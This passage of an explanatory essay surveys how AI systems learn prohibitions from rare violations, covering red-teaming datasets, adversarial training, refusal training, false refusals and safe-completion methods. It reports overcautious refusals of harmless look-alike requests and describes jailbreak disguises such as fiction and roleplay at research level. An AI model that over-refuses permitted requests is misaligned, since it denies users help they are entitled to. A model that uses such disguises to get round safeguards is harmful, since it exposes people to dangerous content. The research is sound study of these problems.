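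A car-racing game was a harder test, because ReQueST had to learn the simulator from images. Cars rarely left the road in ordinary data, and removing the queries with the lowest predicted reward hurt the results most. Realism also mattered more here. Unrealistic images of the road can be hard for a person to interpret, and the method worked best when every run had to follow the simulator.

### ReQueST with human contractors

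In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with people in place of software. The agent had to collect three apples in a 3D arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the simulator. Contractors spent another 10 hours giving numerical feedback on 700 simulated clips. For each clip, a contractor drew a curve that rated each moment from −1 to 1, with negative values near the edge.

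An ordinary reinforcement learning agent fell off more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, depending on arena size, and every fall during training was a contractor's mistake. The ReQueST agent collected two apples on average while the ordinary agent collected all three, but the ordinary agent had the true rewards to learn from.

The team then removed every exploratory run that contained a fall and rebuilt everything from the rest. The new agent was about as safe as the old one, although its simulator had been trained without any falls. This worked because the contractors had marked down the moments near the edge. Rahtz and colleagues point out that it won't work for every prohibition. A robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor is safe until it lets go, so a judge has no warning stage to mark down.

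A simulator makes violations harmless, but someone still has to make them happen often enough to learn from, because rare events are a problem there too. In one version, contractors only labeled clips as good if the agent ate an apple, unsafe if it was near the edge, and neutral otherwise. Only about 10 of the first 500 simulated clips showed the agent eating an apple, and the resulting agent barely managed to eat one.

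### Inferring violations from what people avoid

People's behaviour can also reveal what they consider forbidden. If human couriers on the estate always take a twelve-minute path when an eight-minute shortcut is available, something is probably wrong with the shortcut.

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) turns this into an algorithm. The algorithm takes demonstrations of people completing tasks safely, along with the quantity they are trying to minimise, such as distance. It then generates ways to do the same tasks that reduce this quantity further. An optimal demonstrator would have used one of these if it were allowed, so the algorithm treats them all as violations. It needs no comparisons or labels of unsafe behaviour.

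Their simplest example is a grid of 25 cells, each either allowed or forbidden, so there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible rules. Each cell a demonstrator enters must be allowed, which halves the number of possible rules. The inferred violations reduce that number much further.

| Demonstrations | Possible rules, using safe paths only | Possible rules, adding inferred violations |
|---|---|---|
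| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

No further demonstration could narrow down the last three possibilities, because two cells remained uncertain and no task had a more efficient path through only one of them.

In general, the method can prove that a place is forbidden only if it lies within one step of the forbidden region's edge. That can be enough, since a robot that can't cross the edge can't reach the middle. A bigger limitation is that crossing some stretches of the edge may never shorten a route. Like ACOL, which skips options that can't win, the method learns nothing about whether a slow route across the play area is forbidden.

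It also assumes that the learner knows everything else people care about. If the couriers avoid the residents' lawn because it is muddy, the algorithm infers that the lawn is forbidden. Chou and colleagues allow for imperfect demonstrators by treating routes slightly better than the demonstrated one as only probably unsafe. But a person who strongly dislikes mud isn't making a mistake, so that adjustment doesn't solve the problem.

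Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Learning Logic Constraints from Demonstration*, use similar reasoning to create negative examples. They train an agent that ignores the rules and look for places where it goes but experts don't. A second network then turns these examples into a readable rule, which in their test was "x < 10.9 and y > 7.6". The rule's area overlapped well with the true forbidden area, scoring 0.86 out of 1. The overlap fell to 0.81 when 10% of the experts broke the rule, 0.67 when 20% did and 0.40 when 30% did.

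Baert and colleagues consider the method robust up to 20% violations, which seems generous, but the delivery robot's log has only 0.1%. Rare violations help this kind of method because they make it more obvious that people are avoiding something. This only works if people had a reason to go there. Nobody drives through the gap in the hedge if it doesn't lead anywhere useful, so its absence from the log isn't evidence that driving through it is prohibited.

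### Red-teaming datasets

A chatbot developer can have people try to provoke harmful responses, which is called red-teaming. The best-known red-teaming datasets are several years old and came from chatbots much weaker than current ones, but they still show how developers turned provoked violations into preference data.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers talk with Anthropic's models and try to elicit harmful responses. At each turn the model offered two responses, and the worker chose the more harmful one. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) described this process in more detail in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* and released a larger collection of conversations. For *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) took opening questions largely from that collection and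 had Alpaca-7B, the model that Safe RLHF started from, answer them. A separate team of more than 70 people then judged the answers.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Other judgements | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | About 44,000, for harmfulness | None used in training | The workers who provoked the responses |
| Ganguli and colleagues | One at each turn of 38,961 conversations, for harmfulness | A rating from 0 to 4 of how well each attempt succeeded | The workers who provoked the responses |
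| Ji and colleagues | 361,903 for harmlessness and as many for helpfulness | 333,963 safety labels on 99,734 different answers | Separate annotators |

Red-teaming can produce enough violations to learn from. Workers in Ganguli and colleagues' project considered about 35% of their attempts successful, while a chatbot that gets one dangerous request in 1,000 has a violation rate of at most 0.1%. Ji and colleagues' annotators labelled 55% of answers unsafe. If answers to the same question were independent, about 49% of the pairs, or nearly 180,000, would be mixed, with one safe and one unsafe answer. The true number is probably lower, because some questions invite harmful answers more than others. Even so, the delivery robot's operator would need tens of millions of random pairs to get as many mixed ones.

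The datasets also contain many pairs in which both responses are harmful. Such pairs almost never appear in a random sample of ordinary behaviour, and they can teach a cost model that one violation is worse than another. Of the three datasets, only the one from Ji and colleagues also has safety labels to fix the zero point.

In their dataset, safe answers always rank above unsafe ones for harmlessness, so a comparison adds information beyond the safety labels only when both answers are safe or both are unsafe. Annotators agreed 82% of the time on labels and 61% of the time on harmlessness comparisons. Chance alone would produce about 50% agreement on each.

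Judges also agreed poorly about what counts as a successful attempt. Ganguli and colleagues had three more people review 1,000 of the conversations. Agreement among the ratings was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, and rose to 0.49 when the team reduced the ratings to success or failure. The team doubted that crowdworkers could judge responses that required expert knowledge. A crowdworker can see that a chatbot has tried to explain how to make a weapon, but probably can't tell whether the instructions would work, so the comparisons may favour the wrong response.

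### What choosing the worse response left out

Bai and colleagues found that many of their early models were too cautious and gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The team attributed part of the problem to asking workers to choose the more harmful response.

With only two responses, choosing the worse one also identifies the better one, so asking for the worse one loses no information. The problem was that the conversation then continued from the harmful response, so after the first turn, most of the data came from conversations that had already gone wrong. The models were trained on plenty of harmful responses but never learned what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request would look like.

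A flat refusal already scored near the top of the range in this data, so training did little to push the model towards anything better. Bai and colleagues wanted a "hostage negotiator", a model that could explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it. They recommended that other developers have workers choose the best response and continue from there. But some workers made errors because they found it confusing to provoke harm and then choose the least harmful response. Developers could instead have different people provoke and judge the responses, as Ji and colleagues did.

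The dataset also contained few, if any, violations that only later models would commit, because its harmlessness data came almost entirely from earlier ones. Bai and colleagues later retrained their models about once a week and collected 22,000 new comparisons from them, but all of these were about helpfulness.

Collecting such violations becomes harder as models improve. Ganguli and colleagues found that models trained with human feedback became harder to red-team as they grew larger when judged by a learned harmlessness score, though the workers' own ratings of success showed no clear trend with size. Paid attackers only postpone the shortage of violations that comes with a safer policy.

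### Adversarial training

A model trained on one set of violations may still have other weaknesses, so adversarial training repeats the process. People look for examples that the model gets wrong, developers train on those examples, and people attack the new model. Dai and colleagues used this method in their later rounds of red-teaming for Safe RLHF.

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tested the approach on a rule that people could easily judge. A language model continued short stories, and a classifier had to block any continuation in which a character was injured. The team trained the classifier on safety labels rather than pairwise comparisons. Only 2.4% of ordinary continuations broke the rule, so they began with stories chosen to make injuries more likely. They then collected three sets of examples designed to fool the classifier.

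| Source of training examples | Number | Share that labellers judged injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Stories chosen for likely injuries | 166,210 | 10% |
| Examples written by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
| Automatic paraphrases of those examples | 12,514 | 21% |
| Rewrites with help from software | 4,904 | 62% |

Contractors could submit a handwritten example only if they believed it was injurious, but the labellers disagreed with them more than half the time. Treating every submission as a violation would have added hundreds of false violations to the training data. Paraphrases increased the number of injurious examples from about 700 to more than 3,000, but they also needed labels because most of them weren't injurious.

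Adversarial training made the classifier harder to fool. Contractors' average time to find a failure rose from 13 minutes to 26 with the software, and from 20 to 44 without it. But at 26 minutes each, one person working eight hours could still find about 18 failures a day, which would be far too many if the failures were nerve-agent instructions.

Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary continuations. The original classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries, and the later versions missed 2 or 3. There was hardly any room to improve, because Ziegler and colleagues had set a strict threshold that blocked anything scoring above about 0.18%. If the scores were accurate probabilities, that threshold would suit someone who considered a miss about 550 times as bad as a false alarm.

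The strict threshold blocked about a quarter of harmless continuations, but readers rated the stories that got through almost as highly as unfiltered ones. The system could generate another continuation whenever the classifier blocked one, so being too cautious did unusually little harm. The delivery robot can also try another route, but a user with a legitimate question about chemistry may have no harmless substitute for the answer.

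### When produced violations differ from real ones

These violations reflect the people who produced them. About 50 of Ganguli and colleagues' 324 workers made roughly 80% of the attempts. Some reused a single template to get through more paid tasks. The most common topics were discrimination and hate speech, while terrorism and self-harm were much less common. The models had learned some programming, but nobody in the dataset asked them for harmful code. The researchers themselves found successful kinds of attack that the workers had missed.

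Ji and colleagues' questions came mostly from the same workers, so their much larger dataset has many of the same omissions. Automation can reproduce these omissions too. Ganguli and colleagues describe earlier work in which a language model generated attacks, starting from a dataset that people had written. *Constitutional AI* (2022) instead automated the judging of harmlessness with AI feedback and kept human feedback for helpfulness. This makes comparisons cheaper, but it can't reveal a kind of violation that no person or model has elicited.

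Even with violations of the right kind, a model can learn to penalize the wrong thing. Suppose the operator steers the robot into the play area by remote control, which makes it swerve slightly. Every violation in the training data then has two features that no clean run has, the play area and the swerve, and the data provide no way to separate their effects. A linear cost model with the usual penalty on large weights will assign a cost to both.

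If this model gives clean runs a cost of −4 and staged violations a cost of +4, and the two features are equally prominent, each accounts for half the difference. A real violation has no swerve, so its cost is 0, or a 50% chance of being unsafe. If the swerve is twice as prominent as the play area, it accounts for four-fifths of the difference, and the real violation's cost falls to −2.4, or an 8% chance of being unsafe. The model would still perform perfectly when tested on other staged violations, but a policy trained against it could learn that entering the play area is fine as long as the robot drives smoothly.

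Red-teaming data can mislead a model in the same way. Bai and colleagues trained their reward models only on responses written by language models, and these reward models were sometimes confidently wrong about human-written ones. In the worst case, the reward model strongly preferred a fluent but subtly false answer to an honest admission of ignorance. Bai and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar source may explain the failure. The Alpaca-7B answers in the first release of BeaverTails averaged only 61 words, so a cost model trained on them may not recognise harm in a long, competent answer from a current model.

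Ziegler and colleagues' results show how much the choice of attacker matters. Their contractors tended to submit borderline cases, with indirect or ambiguous injuries. Using the same software, the researchers found much more blatant injuries that the classifier allowed, partly because they searched differently. The attacks that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on earlier versions, so most of these weaknesses had been there from the start without anyone finding them.

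Developers can check for this problem by splitting the data according to who produced it. If a cost model trained on violations from 40 workers misses many from another 10, it has probably learned the first group's habits. A random split would hide this because the same workers would appear in both the training and test data. But the check detects only differences between the available workers, so it would miss any kind of violation that they all overlooked.

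### Near-miss pairs

The operator can fix the swerve by also steering some clean runs by remote control. Near-miss pairs extend this idea by making two runs as similar as possible except that one breaks the rule. The reason judges prefer the clean run must then be among the few remaining differences.

The table shows three such pairs for the delivery robot, each with a mistaken rule that the pair is evidence against. If the mistaken rule were the real one, judges would have no reason to prefer the clean run.

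| Clean run | Violating run | Mistaken rule |
|---|---|---|
| Drives past the gap in the hedge | Turns through the gap | Never drive beside the hedge |
| Stops just before the north gate | Continues into the play area | Never approach the north gate |
| Goes through a similar gate into the car park | Goes through the north gate | Never drive through a gate |

Chou and colleagues give a calculation that shows why small differences help. Suppose a run visits k places that might be forbidden, and the learner finds out that the run is a violation. At least one of the places must be forbidden, which rules out only the rules that allow all of them. If every combination is still possible, that is a share of

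$$\frac{1}{2^{k}}$$

of the possible rules. A run with 20 such places rules out about one rule in a million. If the run differs from a known safe one in only one place, it rules out half the rules and shows exactly which place is forbidden. Chou and colleagues use this in their algorithm by changing small parts of a safe demonstration and keeping the rest fixed.

Runs that come close to a violation without committing one are just as useful for avoiding false alarms. RLSF wrongly treated the lane leading to the north gate as unsafe, because only 4 of the 14 runs that used it were clean. Ten more clean runs that went down the lane and stopped before the gate would raise that to 14 of 24. RLSF would then treat the lane as safe and still treat the play area beyond it as unsafe.

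However, near-miss pairs are a poor way to measure how large the penalty should be, because judges will choose the clean run almost every time. Comparing a very late clean run with a punctual run that contains a violation gives a better measure of the penalty, but it reveals less about what the judge objects to.

For a chatbot, a near-miss pair might consist of two histories of chemical weapons that are identical except that one includes production instructions. Ordinary red-teaming rarely produces such close pairs, since two separately generated responses usually differ in length, tone and detail as well as in harmfulness. An editor can create the pair by adding the instructions to the clean version, but the edit may leave traces, such as an abrupt change of style, that a cost model could learn to detect instead of the harm. Making a harmless edit of the same length to the clean version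 would remove that clue, but Pukdee and colleagues' warning about fitting the Bradley–Terry model to edited responses would still apply.

ReQueST can find material for near-miss pairs automatically. In the navigation test, once the reward model had learned roughly where the trap was, the runs for which its predictions were least certain clustered around the trap's edge. The operator could ask a judge to compare runs from either side of that edge. ReQueST would need to find the trap first, though, just as an operator who edits runs by hand would need to know about the gap in the hedge before making a pair there.

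## Refusal training

A chatbot developer has one advantage over the delivery robot's operator, which is that the right response to most forbidden requests is a refusal, and refusals are easy to write. The developer can write a request for nerve-agent instructions, pair it with a refusal and train the model on both before it has done anything wrong. But developers can only write the requests they think of, so the method's value depends on how training on a few refusals affects the model's responses to all other requests.

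### Three ways to teach a refusal

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect requests, write a good response to each and train the model to reproduce the responses. A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Training minimises

$$L = -\sum_i \ln \pi(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

where x is the request, y_i is the i-th token of the written response and π is the probability that the model gives to that token. If a refusal begins with "Sorry" and the model gives that word a probability of 1%, the word adds 4.6 to the loss. At 99%, it adds only 0.01.

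Refusal examples make violations less likely, even though they contain no violations or comparisons, because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Once an answer has a 99% probability of starting with "Sorry", all the answers that start differently share the remaining 1%, including dangerous ones that nobody has thought of.

The second method uses preference pairs, each with a refusal and a compliant answer to the same harmful request, so every pair is a mixed pair with exactly one violation. A developer can make 10,000 mixed pairs from 10,000 harmful requests, whereas the robot's operator would need about five million random pairs to get as many. DPO can train directly on the mixed pairs.

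However, training on a pair only raises the odds of the refusal against the one violation in that pair. Suppose a model refuses 40% of the time, gives dangerous answer A 40% of the time and gives dangerous answer B 20% of the time. If training changes these shares to 20%, 1% and 79%, the odds of the refusal against A rise from 1 to 1 to 20 to 1. The DPO loss falls, but the model now gives a dangerous answer 80% of the time instead of 60%. Fine-tuning on good responses first makes this outcome less likely. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes that order as typical.

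In the third method, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and a grader scores them. The grader may be a person, a reward model or another language model. It can penalise answer B as soon as the model produces it. But once the model refuses nearly everything it should, it produces hardly any violations to penalise, and the developer has the same shortage of violations as an operator whose robot has become safer.

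### How few examples are enough?

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of how many safety examples it takes to make a model less harmful. The researchers took requests from Ganguli and colleagues' red-teaming data and had GPT-3.5 write safe responses, most of them refusals. They then added between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 ordinary ones and fine-tuned the original 7-billion-parameter Llama model on the mix. Without safety examples, 44 of the 50 responses to malicious instructions that they checked by hand were unsafe. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce it substantially. Adding the examples did not measurably reduce general ability.

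When the training data included 2,000 safety examples (9% of the total), the model gave overcautious responses to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones.

Later studies used even fewer safety examples. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Before Refusal*, fine-tuned 15 models on 2,000 examples, including 200 safety examples. Llama 2 70B, trained with plain refusals as the safety responses, complied with 1% of the requests in a test of malicious instructions. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on 256 safety examples and 1,024 ordinary ones, and it then complied with 2% of harmful requests on each of two tests. Neither study used comparisons in training.

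A few hundred examples are enough to make a model refuse most direct requests for harm, but not enough to establish a prohibition. If the model complies with 1% of these requests, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer.

An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, offer a good explanation for the surprisingly large effect of so few examples. They trained models on responses alone, with the requests removed. The training data had 1,000 ordinary responses and 100, 200 or 500 refusals. Although the models were never trained on a harmful request paired with a refusal, they refused harmful requests in tests at rates approaching those of models trained on requests and responses together. An and colleagues conclude that models learn to understand requests during pretraining. The models then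 only have to learn the policy of declining from the refusals.

The test is somewhat confounded because the refusals included reasons. A response that describes burglary as illegal reveals most of the missing request. But Bianchi and colleagues found something similar. Even their model without safety training gave safe answers when asked whether a hateful claim was true, but it often complied when told to write an argument for the claim, so it seems to have recognised the problem without having learned to decline.

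If this explanation is right, a few hundred examples are enough only for prohibitions that are already familiar from pretraining. Pretraining data contains many texts about nerve agents, but a rule against driving on the residents' lawn of one housing estate could take many more examples, because the data contains nothing about that lawn.

Small datasets also miss some of the ways people phrase requests. Bianchi and colleagues found that models trained on harmful questions ("How do I...?") complied with harmful instructions ("Write a guide to...") more often than models trained on instructions did. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) found a larger gap. They fine-tuned five models on harmful requests in standard Arabic, and the best versions refused about 90% to 93% of harmful requests on a test mostly in standard Arabic. On a separate test in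 Arabizi (Arabic typed in Latin letters), none reached 90% and three refused fewer than 55%. The automatic judge was less accurate on Arabizi, so these figures are rough.

### When an alarming word becomes the rule

A user who asks how to kill a Python process wants to stop a computer program. A model that declines to help has made a false refusal, which means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a forbidden one. False refusals are what one would expect from training data like this:

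| | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Contains an alarming word | 200 | 0 |
| No alarming word | 0 | 1,800 |

The rules "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse requests that contain an alarming word" both fit all 2,000 examples, so the data provide no reason to prefer the first. The second is easier to learn because the model doesn't have to work out what the user wants. The operator who staged violations by remote control had the same problem because every recorded violation included a swerve.

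Training on refusals alone makes matters worse because the data contain no harmless requests, so the rule "refuse everything" also fits. When Zbib and colleagues tried this, three of their five models were refusing more than 80% of harmless requests within 10 training steps, and the other two within 30. Adding helpful examples restored most of the models' ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but no single mixture worked for every model. When refusals made up 5% of the examples, one model, ALLaM, refused 92.4% of harmful requests and 17.7% of harmless ones, while another, Fanar, refused only 79.0% of harmful requests.

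Ordinary helpful examples seldom contain alarming words, so they add few examples to the empty cell at the top right of the table. Developers have to fill it deliberately with borderline examples, which pair a harmless request that looks harmful with a helpful answer.

*Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) gives the most striking result, though it is mainly about a different gap. In ordinary safety data, refusals come at the start of a response, so a model that has begun a harmful answer rarely stops. Of Llama 3 8B's 480 refusals under attack, 478 came within the first five tokens. The new method trains the model to refuse after the beginning of a harmful answer, and to say "sorry" at every point in a harmful answer. The table shows the results for Llama 3 70B, with success rates averaged over six kinds of attack.

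| Training | Successful attacks | Harmless look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 70.6% | 18.8% |
| New method | 8.8% | 64.0% |
| New method plus 200 borderline examples | 13.2% | 18.0% |

The method stopped most attacks but made the model refuse nearly two-thirds of harmless requests that looked harmful. Adding 200 borderline examples to a training set of about 63,000 reversed this over-refusal. The final model answered harmless requests about as readily as one with ordinary safety training, and it resisted attacks far better.

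There are two reasons for caution. The 200 examples came from XSTest, which also supplied the test prompts, so the model may partly have learned that collection's style. The attack success rate also rose by half, from 8.8% to 13.2%, which is a substantial decrease in safety for a strict prohibition, though the paper calls it minor.

Preference pairs can also supply contrast if some of them rank a helpful answer to a harmless request above a refusal. Zbib and colleagues trained their fine-tuned models on 10,000 pairs of this kind and 10,000 that ranked a refusal above a harmful answer. The table shows the four models with direct results.

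| Model | Harmful requests refused, before and after | Harmless requests refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 92.3%, 88.1% | 16.5%, 16.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 92.8%, 86.1% | 22.6%, 17.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92.4%, 89.5% | 18.6%, 13.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.8%, 96.2% | 22.0%, 31.3% |

No model improved on both measures. The pairs mostly changed how readily each model refused, not how well it separated harmful requests from harmless ones. This may be because the harmless requests came from a general collection instead of a set that resembled harmful requests, so the important cell may have stayed almost empty.

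Some failed refusals aren't harmful, which matters for interpreting these numbers. Zbib and colleagues had people examine 44 responses that failed to properly refuse a harmful request, and 25 were harmful. The other 19 were confused, redirected the user to something safe, or mixed a refusal with some of the forbidden content.

Training data for classifiers can also lack a whole category of examples. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found that a widely used dataset for training safety classifiers had no harmful responses that contained a refusal. A classifier cannot learn from such data that an apology followed by dangerous instructions is still dangerous.

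Developers can look for these gaps before training by listing the features that might matter and counting the examples of violations for each combination. When violations are rare, most combinations will have none. Ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 combinations, and the ten violations in the delivery robot's log can cover at most ten of them. The operator can't add examples for every combination, but can start with those where a plausible but wrong rule would give a different result from the real one.

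### Reasons and refusal statements

Another remedy is to change what the refusals contain. Most combine a stock statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", with a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. Kim and Kim trained models on the same harmful requests but varied which parts of the refusal the responses included. The first two columns of results show how often the models answered harmless requests from XSTest that resemble harmful ones, and the last two show how often they complied with malicious requests.

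| Training responses | Harmless, Llama 3.1 8B | Harmless, Mistral 7B | Malicious, Llama 3.1 8B | Malicious, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement and rationale | 39% | 49% | 2% | 0% |
| Statement only | 48% | 56% | 2% | 1% |
| Rationale only | 71% | 75% | 6% | 6% |
| Rationale that names the requested act | 80% | 83% | 5% | 8% |

Leaving out the stock statement greatly reduced false refusals, and naming the act ("counterfeiting money is illegal" instead of "this kind of behaviour is illegal") reduced them further. The pattern was the same with larger safety datasets.

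The loss of safety that Kim and Kim describe as rare is large enough to matter. With the best rationales, Mistral made 34 fewer false refusals per 100 harmless look-alikes but committed 8 more violations per 100 malicious requests. If both kinds of request were equally common, the change would be worthwhile only if a violation were less than about four times as bad as a false refusal. If look-alikes were 100 times as common as malicious requests, the limit would be about 425 times. Violations involving insults could fall below that limit, but those involving nerve agents probably wouldn't.

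A further experiment shows how a model can learn to treat a single word as a reason to refuse. Kim and Kim chose five words (drug, kill, money, steal and shoot) and trained five versions of Llama on rationales for the same 256 harmful requests. In each version, they added the refusal statement only to the 51 or so responses whose requests contained one chosen word. The version with statements on "shoot" requests answered 72% of harmless questions about shooting, such as where to shoot a good photo, while the other four versions answered 88% to 90%.

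The same happened with every word, though for "money" the gap was only three questions out of 50 (36% against 42%). The effect also partly spread beyond the chosen word. When the statements were attached to other words, the model answered fewer harmless money questions than the model trained without any statements, which answered 60%.

The wording of the statement is only part of the explanation. When Kim and Kim began every rationale with "Thank you for asking!", Llama answered 44% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, down from 71%. A fixed opening that appears only on safety examples may teach the model to associate certain words in a request with that opening, whatever the opening means.

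Si and colleagues used 200 safety examples in which each response began with a reflection on the request and ended with a standard refusal. With reflections written by GPT-4, Llama 2 70B answered 96% of harmless look-alikes, up from 64% with plain refusals, and its compliance with malicious requests stayed at 1%. Reflections that a model wrote for itself were less reliable, and Gemma 2 9B's compliance with malicious requests rose from 7% to 10% with them. Kim and Kim also found that Llama answered more look-alikes when the refusal statement came at the end (60%) than when it came at the beginning (39%).

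Rationales are useful when violations are rare because each one identifies the feature that makes a request forbidden, which a learner would otherwise have to infer from comparisons or safety labels. A near-miss pair also identifies this feature, but it requires two responses instead of one.

### Choosing adversarial examples

It is easier to train a model to refuse direct requests for forbidden information than to refuse disguised ones. People disguise these requests as fiction, code or roleplay, and a developer with a limited budget has to choose which disguises to train on.

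Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, collected 1,494 jailbreak prompts from 32 papers and tested whether their selection method chooses better training prompts than random choice. They ran every prompt through Mistral 7B and recorded the numbers computed at one of its middle layers, called activations. Prompts that looked very different as text often produced similar activations, so training on both might add little. The method repeatedly picks the prompt whose activations are farthest from those of the prompts already picked. The team then fine-tuned the model on ordinary instructions plus 50 to 100 selected or random prompts, and counted explicit refusals on two sets of 2,000 adversarial queries.

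| Adversarial examples | First test, selected | First test, random | Second test, selected | Second test, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 141 | 125 | 174 | 169 |
| 60 | 388 | 376 | 382 | 363 |
| 70 | 402 | 379 | 540 | 515 |
| 80 | 437 | 402 | 690 | 660 |
| 90 | 452 | 437 | 824 | 795 |
| 100 | 498 | 461 | 940 | 905 |

Selected examples produced more refusals than random ones in all 12 comparisons, by between 5 and 37. Any one of these differences could be due to chance, but their consistency suggests a real, though small, advantage. On the first test, 80 selected examples did as well as 90 random ones, and going from 50 random examples to 100 added 336 refusals, about nine times the most that selection added in any comparison. Doubling the number of examples is therefore the better first step for a developer who can do it.

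Even the best model explicitly refused only a quarter of the queries in the first test and under half in the second. Choosing well among known jailbreaks also can't help with a jailbreak that isn't in the collection, just as choosing among the robot's logged runs can't reveal the gap in the hedge.

### Writing the rule down

All these methods require the model to infer a rule from examples. Developers can instead write the rule down, and now do so in several ways that differ in how much of the written rule reaches the trained model.

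In *Constitutional AI*, a language model provides the feedback on harmlessness by comparing responses using a short list of written principles. The method's aims included letting developers change the rules without collecting new human feedback and eliminating the evasive responses that Bai and colleagues had found in their earlier models. Developers can generate as many comparisons as they want from the principles, but the reward model still learns only from which response was preferred in each one. Even if a principle clearly separates allowed responses from forbidden ones, the comparisons don't record that distinction.

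OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) uses more detailed rules. For a request that the model should refuse, a simplified rule gives 7 points to a short apology with a statement of inability. It deducts a point for each bad quality, such as a judgemental tone, and gives 1 point to any refusal that contains forbidden content. The method fits a safety reward to the rankings that such rules produce, using only features that record whether particular statements about the response are true. It combines this reward with a reward model trained only for helpfulness.

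This helps with the size of the penalty, which ordinary comparisons leave undetermined. If the helpfulness model gives dangerous instructions 6 points and a refusal 1, the developer can calculate that the safety reward has to favour the refusal by more than 5 for the total to follow the rule. But the penalty is still finite, and a dangerous answer that scored much higher for helpfulness than any in the fitting data could outweigh it.

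Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for its o1 and o3 models, teaches a model the text of its rules. As Yuan and colleagues describe it, developers first write a specification for each category of request, such as privacy or illicit behaviour. They attach the specification to a request, and a reasoning model writes out its reasoning and an answer. A second model, which also has the specification, filters out examples with unsafe answers. Developers then remove the specification from the requests and train on the remaining examples, so the model has to learn to recall the rules and reason about them without being shown them. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to reward the model for refusing when it should.

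Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, replaces an earlier list of standalone principles with reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants, but keeps firm rules for a few especially high-stakes cases. This resembles the distinction between preferences and prohibitions.

A written rule specifies the boundary that pairwise comparisons can't. If two operators' judges gave identical answers but only one operator forbade robots from going on the lawn, a one-sentence rule would make that difference clear. A rule also covers cases that nobody has recorded. For example, "Never enter the play area" forbids entering through the gap in the hedge, even if no robot has found the gap yet.

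Someone still has to decide what a written rule covers, such as whether one wheel over the kerb counts as entering. Under OpenAI's revised policy on illicit behaviour, the test is whether a response would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. A model may describe common methods of car theft in broad terms but may not give targeted help. Many responses fall between those two and require judgement, and a grader without expert knowledge may not notice when a chemistry answer breaks the policy. A model can label examples from a written rule inexpensively, but it repeats its misunderstandings of the rule in every example.

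A model can also learn a rule and fail to apply it. Yuan and colleagues used two differently worded requests to ask o3 for the same technical details about igniting a firework composition. o3 recalled the policy and refused when the request sounded like it came from someone trying to light the firework from a distance, but gave a full answer when it read like an engineering exercise. The information was equally dangerous both times, but the training had focused on whether to refuse the request, not on what the answer would contain.

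### Partial answers instead of refusals

OpenAI's response was to grade the output instead. Yuan and colleagues call the method safe-completion training, and OpenAI used it for GPT-5 in August 2025. The model learns to choose between a full answer, a partial answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, the reward for a response is

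$$r = h \times s$$

where h is its helpfulness and s is its safety, both between 0 and 1. Helpfulness includes indirect help, so a refusal with good alternatives can score well. A severe violation has s = 0 and a minor or borderline one falls somewhere in between. Models do the grading, with no human comparisons at this stage.

Suppose a user asks a chemistry question with both innocent and dangerous uses. A complete recipe has h = 1 and s = 0, so its reward is 0. A general explanation with h = 0.7 and s = 1 gets 0.7, and a flat refusal with h = 0.1 gets 0.1. The general explanation gets the highest reward, which seems right.

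The team compared a refusal-trained model with a safe-completion model. Both were similar to o4-mini and differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, safe-completion training improved safety where the user's intent was unclear and kept it at a similar level elsewhere. Safety got slightly worse for malicious requests for illicit help, though the extra failures were probably less serious. Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. In direct comparisons, they found the safe-completion model more helpful 53% of the time and less helpful 30%.

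The new method also made unsafe responses less harmful. On prompts about biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Those two models differ in many other ways, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the training method. But in the controlled comparison, unsafe responses were also less harmful on the wider set of prompts. This is good evidence that models shouldn't be forced to choose between refusing and complying in full when most requests fall in between.

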